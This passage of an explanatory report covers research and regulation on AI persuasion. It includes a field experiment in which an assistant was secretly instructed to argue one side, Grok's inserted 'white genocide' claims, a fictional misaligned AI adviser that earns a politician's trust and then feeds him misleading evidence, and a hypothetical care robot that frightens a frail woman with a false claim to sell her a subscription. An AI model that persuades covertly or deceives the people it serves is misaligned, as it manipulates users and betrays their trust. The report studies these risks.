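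The people who did hear an argument heard very little. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, and each person had an average of about 2.2 such conversations. That is roughly 120 words over eight weeks, compared with 212 words in the single sitting of the open conversation.

The rarity of the hidden arguments can't alone explain their small effect. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations, five times what the researchers found. They estimate that hearing the hidden arguments moved people by 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136). People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings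 heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest but moved no further, so passing remarks apparently persuade only weakly, even when repeated.

Forgetting may also have played a part. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the average. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the data, and people with a recent opening may differ from the rest in other ways.

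An earlier trial on the same platform is less reassuring. In July the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. They had secretly instructed it to tell half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the other half a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 after three weeks and too small to detect after nine. The researchers had not preregistered this trial, but it suggests that hidden persuasion can work when people spend a whole conversation on the subject. An owner who could choose what users talk about would have a more effective way to persuade them than the one tested in the main experiment.

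#### Whether users notice

A chatbot's owner who wants more influence could make it bring up a chosen subject more often. Something like this happened in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began very obviously inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment.

Even with the restrained version used in the experiment, people in the stealth group rated the assistant as more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion has a commercial cost. But the differences were only 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and there was no detectable change in how much people trusted the assistant or how often they used it. A company with a strong enough motive might accept that cost. Its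 customers could also find it harder to give up an expensive robot than to close a website.

### How many people would change

The sceptics' case is easier to judge as a multiplication:

people changed = people targeted × share who engage × effect × share that lasts

The effect here is the net change among people who engage. The table applies the formula, without its last term, to a million people. For the campaign texts, it includes only the long conversations in Tadepalli's example, on the assumption that 15% of the people who replied stayed for an hour.

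| Route | Share who engage | Effect | People changed per million, before fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement offering $1 for a chat | 0.88% (73 in 8,253) | 21 in 100 | About 1,900 |
| Campaign texts | 0.26% (15% of 1.7%) | 21 in 100 | About 540 |
| Hidden persuasion in an assistant | 100%, because the effect already averages in users who heard nothing | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| An open conversation with everyone | 100% | 21 in 100 | 210,000 |

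The hidden method persuades each person far less than an open conversation does, but it changes about five times as many people as the advertisement because nobody drops out before it starts. That comparison holds only if the estimated effect of 1 in 100 is real, and the interval around that estimate runs from 16,000 people moving away from the intended view to 37,000 moving towards it.

If the effect faded as it did in Chen and colleagues' first experiment, where 5 of 13 points remained after five weeks, the 1,900 people would become about 700. The figure of 21 in 100 may also be too high for strangers who click on an advertisement, since it comes from voters who had spent about three months with the platform and took a paid survey.

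The figure of 10,000 also assumes that every user starts out disagreeing, because participants in the experiment heard arguments against their own views. An owner with a cause would push all users the same way, including those who already agreed and so could not be won over. If half of the million agreed at the start, the total would be nearer 5,000.

Suppose that five million people vote in a referendum, a million of them use the same assistant, and 5,000 of those users switch from No to Yes. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 10,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points, which would decide only a very close contest. If all five million used the assistant and switched at the same rate, the margin would move by a full percentage point, and some real contests end that close. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect of this size could matter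 in a close election, although they expect smaller effects on subjects where people have already taken sides.

Advertising has small effects too, and rival campaigns cancel out much of each other's influence. Hidden persuasion through an assistant would be harder to cancel out, because opponents can't answer arguments they never see. But Velez and colleagues point out that the arguments have to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders who keep asking it the same questions could notice when the answers change. That check would be harder to run on what a robot says in somebody's kitchen.

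### When the machine is already in the house

The last row of the table shows the effect of removing the engagement barrier. If everyone had an open conversation with the AI, it would persuade more than a hundred times as many people as with the advertisement, even though it would argue no better. The best reply to the sceptics is therefore that the barrier may not last, because a robot working in people's homes can talk to them without their having to click on anything.

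Chen and colleagues, who are among the sceptics, studied single conversations, but they expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. They add that sustaining such long contact would be expensive. With a household robot, the customer who buys it pays that cost instead of the persuader.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how such trust might grow. In its story, a state politician ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI spends hours helping to limit the damage, and afterwards the politician listens when the AI objects. Much later, the AI presents misleading evidence, a little at a time over a month. The politician thinks hard and remembers occasions when the AI was wrong, but has no better adviser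 to ask.

The story is invented, and it assumes an AI that gives excellent advice for a long time before it deceives anyone. But it describes a kind of persuasion that none of the experiments measured. The politician gives way because of the AI's record, and an AI can't build one in a ten-minute chat with a stranger. A contribution to *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the AI might not need to be very clever. It imagines a likeable system that gets several talented people attached to it and then encourages them.

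#### What the stealth experiment answers

The experiment removed the first barrier by paying people to talk to the assistant at least ten times a week. They used it to plan and look things up, as they might use a machine at home, and the assistant still rarely had occasion to argue. So living with a machine would expose someone to political persuasion only if politics also came up.

AI seldom persuades people in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterms. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. A few people talk about politics far more often, but their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

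A household robot might have more opportunities to persuade people than the assistant in the experiment did. It could hear the family argue about the news, or start a conversation itself, which the assistant did not do. If it did so often, its owners might notice and object, as Grok's users did. More opportunities did not produce a larger effect in the experiment, but even those with the most opportunities heard an average of fewer than two arguments in eight weeks, so the experiment did not test the effect of daily arguments.

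The result is a poor guide to commercial manipulation, because a robot doesn't have to steer the conversation towards shopping when its owner asks it to order the groceries. Huxiu mentions an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it, when about half would have done so by chance. A choice between two unfamiliar books is easy to influence, and influencing it does little harm. But a machine that runs a household would face many such choices every week, and some, such as which insurance to buy, would involve more money than a book.

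#### What it leaves open

The assistant had no body. Experiments with older robots suggest that people comply more readily with a machine that is physically present, but it is unknown whether a passing remark about politics is more persuasive when a robot makes it while clearing the table.

Participants had known the assistant for about three months by the end of the experiment, and years of contact might deepen their trust. People who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved somewhat further than those who had not (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), but the difference could be due to chance. Long contact might also teach people the assistant's limits. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports research by Jillian Fisher which suggests that people who know more about how AI models work are less easily persuaded by them. Owners who have seen a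 robot make mistakes in household tasks may likewise be more wary of what it says about subjects such as taxes.

All the participants were registered voters, so none were children. In an older experiment, children went along with robots' wrong answers while adults did not. Children also have fewer settled opinions, and they don't decide which machine is in their home, so a child who felt pressured by a robot could not cancel the subscription.

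Isolated people may also be more exposed because someone who talks mostly to a machine hears fewer corrections. A voter who hears a doubtful claim from an assistant will often hear the opposite from a colleague, a sister or the television, and this may explain some of the fading of persuasion in these experiments. The people who answered the researchers' email were more politically engaged than the average voter, so they are probably a poor guide to people who see almost nobody.

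The experiment also could not show what happens when one owner controls many machines. The researchers had the assistant argue against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, spread across three states, so hardly any participant would have met another who had heard the same argument. If every robot in a town favoured the same candidate, neighbours might repeat the robots' claims to each other and take their agreement as a sign that the claims were true. An experiment that compares individuals would miss most of that effect, so researchers would have to randomise whole towns to measure it.

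## How AI companies and governments have judged the risk, 2024 to 2026

In 2025, while much of this evidence was still coming in, three institutions with access to much the same research made different decisions about how seriously to take AI persuasion. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April. The European Union added harmful manipulation to its own list in July, and Google DeepMind did the same in September.

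### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The highest level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

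The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), left persuasion out. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: tests can follow how close a model is to causing that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
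4. Net new: nobody could have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could prevent or repair it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. Severity is a more likely problem than measurability, because a chatbot that shifted an election by a point would not directly kill anyone, whereas researchers have already measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people. Persuasion may also seem to fail the fifth criterion because most of the change in opinion fades within months, but an election result stands even if voters later change their minds back.

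OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would deal with persuasion in other ways. It restricts the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has rules against manipulating political views. These measures mainly target customers who misuse the product. They offer less protection if the company that runs an assistant uses it for hidden persuasion, as Velez and colleagues did in their field experiment.

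Part of the old category remains in OpenAI's "research categories", which cover dangers it studies but does not yet track. One of these is a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". The framework therefore still covers an AI that tricks someone into helping with a cyberattack, but not one that shifts a million people's political opinions.

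The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a research category. OpenAI created the research categories for capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, so failing the criteria doesn't explain why it left persuasion out. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

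OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gives two reasons, neither of them about persuasion: OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the critical level for hacking, and another unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

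Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new level for harmful manipulation. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) keeps it. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over its interactions with people, and if this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would occur without generative AI.

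Before releasing such a model, Google DeepMind would have to assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. It would also have to protect the model from theft, but only at the lowest of the security levels it recommends for critical capabilities. It justifies this level by arguing that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. Under OpenAI's fifth criterion, slow harm would be a reason not to track persuasion at all. The two companies may therefore disagree less about what AI can do than about whether these documents should cover slow harms.

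The threshold is also vague. Google DeepMind calls it exploratory and gives no number for "substantially". It is unclear whether the AI that out-argued champion debaters would come close to it, because much of that AI's effect had faded months later. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, but this tier does not cover manipulation. A model that cheated many customers out of small sums might never reach the threshold.

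The company has at least tested for manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies, reported by Akbulut and colleagues, with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. The AI was least effective on health, where it tried to influence which dietary supplements people preferred, and success in one area did not predict success in another. A household robot might talk about money, food, medicine and politics in one day, so a reassuring result on one topic would be weak evidence about the others. King wrote in March 2026 that the company would next study audio, video, images and the ability to take actions.

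### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025 the European Commission released a code of practice to help them comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four dangers that signatories must give particular attention: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must work out how the harm could happen.

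The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, and refers to large populations and high-stakes decision-makers as its targets. This definition would cover an assistant with a million users, and probably an AI adviser that slowly misleads a politician, but a robot that manipulates one pensioner would fit it poorly. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the wording as too abstract and asks for concrete threats to be named, such as synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting.

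Signing the code is voluntary. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), makers of the most advanced models must take measures against harmful manipulation whether or not they sign, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for these models in August 2026.

European law thus led OpenAI back to the subject of manipulation. To meet its obligations in the EU and California, the company wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports how the company says its safety work fits the code. The framework has three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release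 may work better than testing beforehand.

This argument has some merit, because a persuasive model's effect depends on who uses it and whether anyone listens, which a test before release can't show. But monitoring finds manipulation only after it has begun, and OpenAI can't monitor a downloaded model that runs inside another company's robot. Tests can also reveal important differences between models. For example, GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories when other models complied.

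### Article 5 and a care robot

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI, including manipulative techniques and exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both of these bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service and using it, so a robot's maker and a care company that uses it could each be liable. Xinhua reports that enforcement of these bans was due to begin in August 2026.

Suppose a care robot lives with an 84-year-old woman who can't get out of bed without it. Every evening, as it helps her lie down, it tells her in a worried voice that nobody will know if she falls in the night unless she buys a safety subscription for €40 a month. This is false, because the basic service already alerts her daughter. After two weeks she subscribes.

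| What Article 5 requires | Which ban requires it | Does the care robot meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Manipulative techniques | Probably, because it frightens her with a false claim |
| Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Exploiting vulnerability | Probably, because she is frail and depends on it |
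| The aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour | Both | Yes, if the pressure is why she subscribes |
| A clearly reduced ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision she would not otherwise have made | Manipulative techniques | Probably, because she doesn't know what the basic service includes |
| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Both | Doubtful, at €480 a year |

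The case would probably depend on the last row, significant harm. A charge of €480 a year may well be significant harm for a woman who turns off her heating to afford the subscription, but is unlikely to be for a rich woman. The Act's preamble mentions financial harm and harm that builds up over time, so the case would be stronger if the robot sold her one unnecessary service after another. The EU's older rules against unfair commercial practices might be easier to use, because they do not require significant harm.

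The word "purposefully" could also cause difficulty. If the maker trained the robot only to increase sales, and it learned by itself that bedtime warnings work, the company could argue that nobody chose a manipulative technique. The ban on exploiting vulnerability does not include that word, and both bans cover unintended effects on behaviour. If the robot told the truth and merely asked every evening, the ban on manipulative techniques would be hard to apply. A regulator would instead have to show that the robot was exploiting her dependence, and the preamble protects ordinary lawful advertising.

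### Rules written for machines

The EU also has a law on machines themselves, the Machinery Regulation, which was passed in 2023 and is due to apply from January 2027. Perlo and colleagues say it covers topics ranging from a machine's materials and emergency stops to the danger of being trapped inside it. The regulation also covers machines whose behaviour changes as they learn, and requires that a machine not act "beyond its defined task and movement space".

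The regulation deals with psychology mainly through safety requirements on the stress that working with or near a machine may cause, which could matter if a robot frightened people by coming too close. Persuasion can fall outside these requirements, because a robot can talk its owner into a bad purchase without causing stress. A lawyer might argue that selling subscriptions goes beyond a care robot's defined task, but the maker could include sales in the definition. The regulation also requires companies to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year, but a sales pitch would probably not count as such a decision.

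Perlo and colleagues compared US, EU and British rules for ordinary robots, self-driving vehicles and AI agents without bodies. They found that the rules for all three technologies covered physical harm at least partially, but that there was a significant lack of rules on emotional attachment and on concentrated economic or political power. They think the EU AI Act's protection of fundamental rights could be extended to unhealthy attachment, but only if lawmakers spelled out how.

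These gaps matter because robots might add to the risk through attachment, dependence on whoever owns the machines, or force, while existing law was mostly written to stop machines from injuring people by accident. Perlo and colleagues' ratings are their own judgements from 2025, and they say their review is not exhaustive and concentrates on civilian uses. The same gaps exist for AI without a body, so lawmakers have not overlooked robots in particular.

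### Whether labels and lessons protect people

Since August 2026, EU law has also required chatbots and other interactive AI systems to tell people they are dealing with AI. Xinhua reports that the Commission wants the rule to reduce both deception and manipulation. Labels should make it harder to deceive people about who is speaking, but the evidence that they reduce manipulation is poor. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which labelling messages as AI-generated or possibly biased did not reliably make them less persuasive. Tomaino's experiments even suggest that people argue back less when they think they are talking with AI.

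The woman with the care robot already knows it is a machine. A notice that its maker earns money when she subscribes, or that the basic service already covers falls, would protect her better.

Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how AI works instead. They built a game in which the player acts as a language model in training, first predicting the next word, then imitating example answers, then picking the replies that earn the highest reward. The game also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. Of the 274 Americans in the analysis, 141 played the game and 133 watched a video on the history of AI. Each then chatted with an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money out of them for no stated cause, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

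The game lowered the odds that the AI would succeed by 42%. This doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in, because odds compare the people who were persuaded with those who were not:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If 50 people in a hundred would normally give in, the game would lower that to about 37 (an odds ratio of 0.58). The 95% interval runs from a 66% reduction in the odds to a 1% reduction, so the true number could be anywhere from about 25 to just under 50. The evidence for an effect is therefore borderline (p = 0.045).

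It is also unclear whether the game taught people to recognise manipulation or just to say no. Players were persuaded less often in all three situations, including the request from a real charity. But players who did pay gave more to the charity than people in the video group did, and less to the AI without a cause. These comparisons involve few people, and the payments were probably hypothetical, since participants earning $12 an hour gave average amounts above $40. In the hotel chats, players rated the AI as more ethical than other participants did, although it was steering players too. Players had the conversation soon after the game, so the experiment can't show whether the lesson would last.

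None of this work involved a robot. Fan and colleagues tested their game in chats on a screen, Google DeepMind had not yet studied even audio, and Costello and colleagues tried their accuracy instruction only in written conversation. The protection might not carry over to robots. Someone who knows how a model chooses its next word may find it easier to doubt a typed claim about a hotel, but the woman of 84 would still have no other way to get out of bed.
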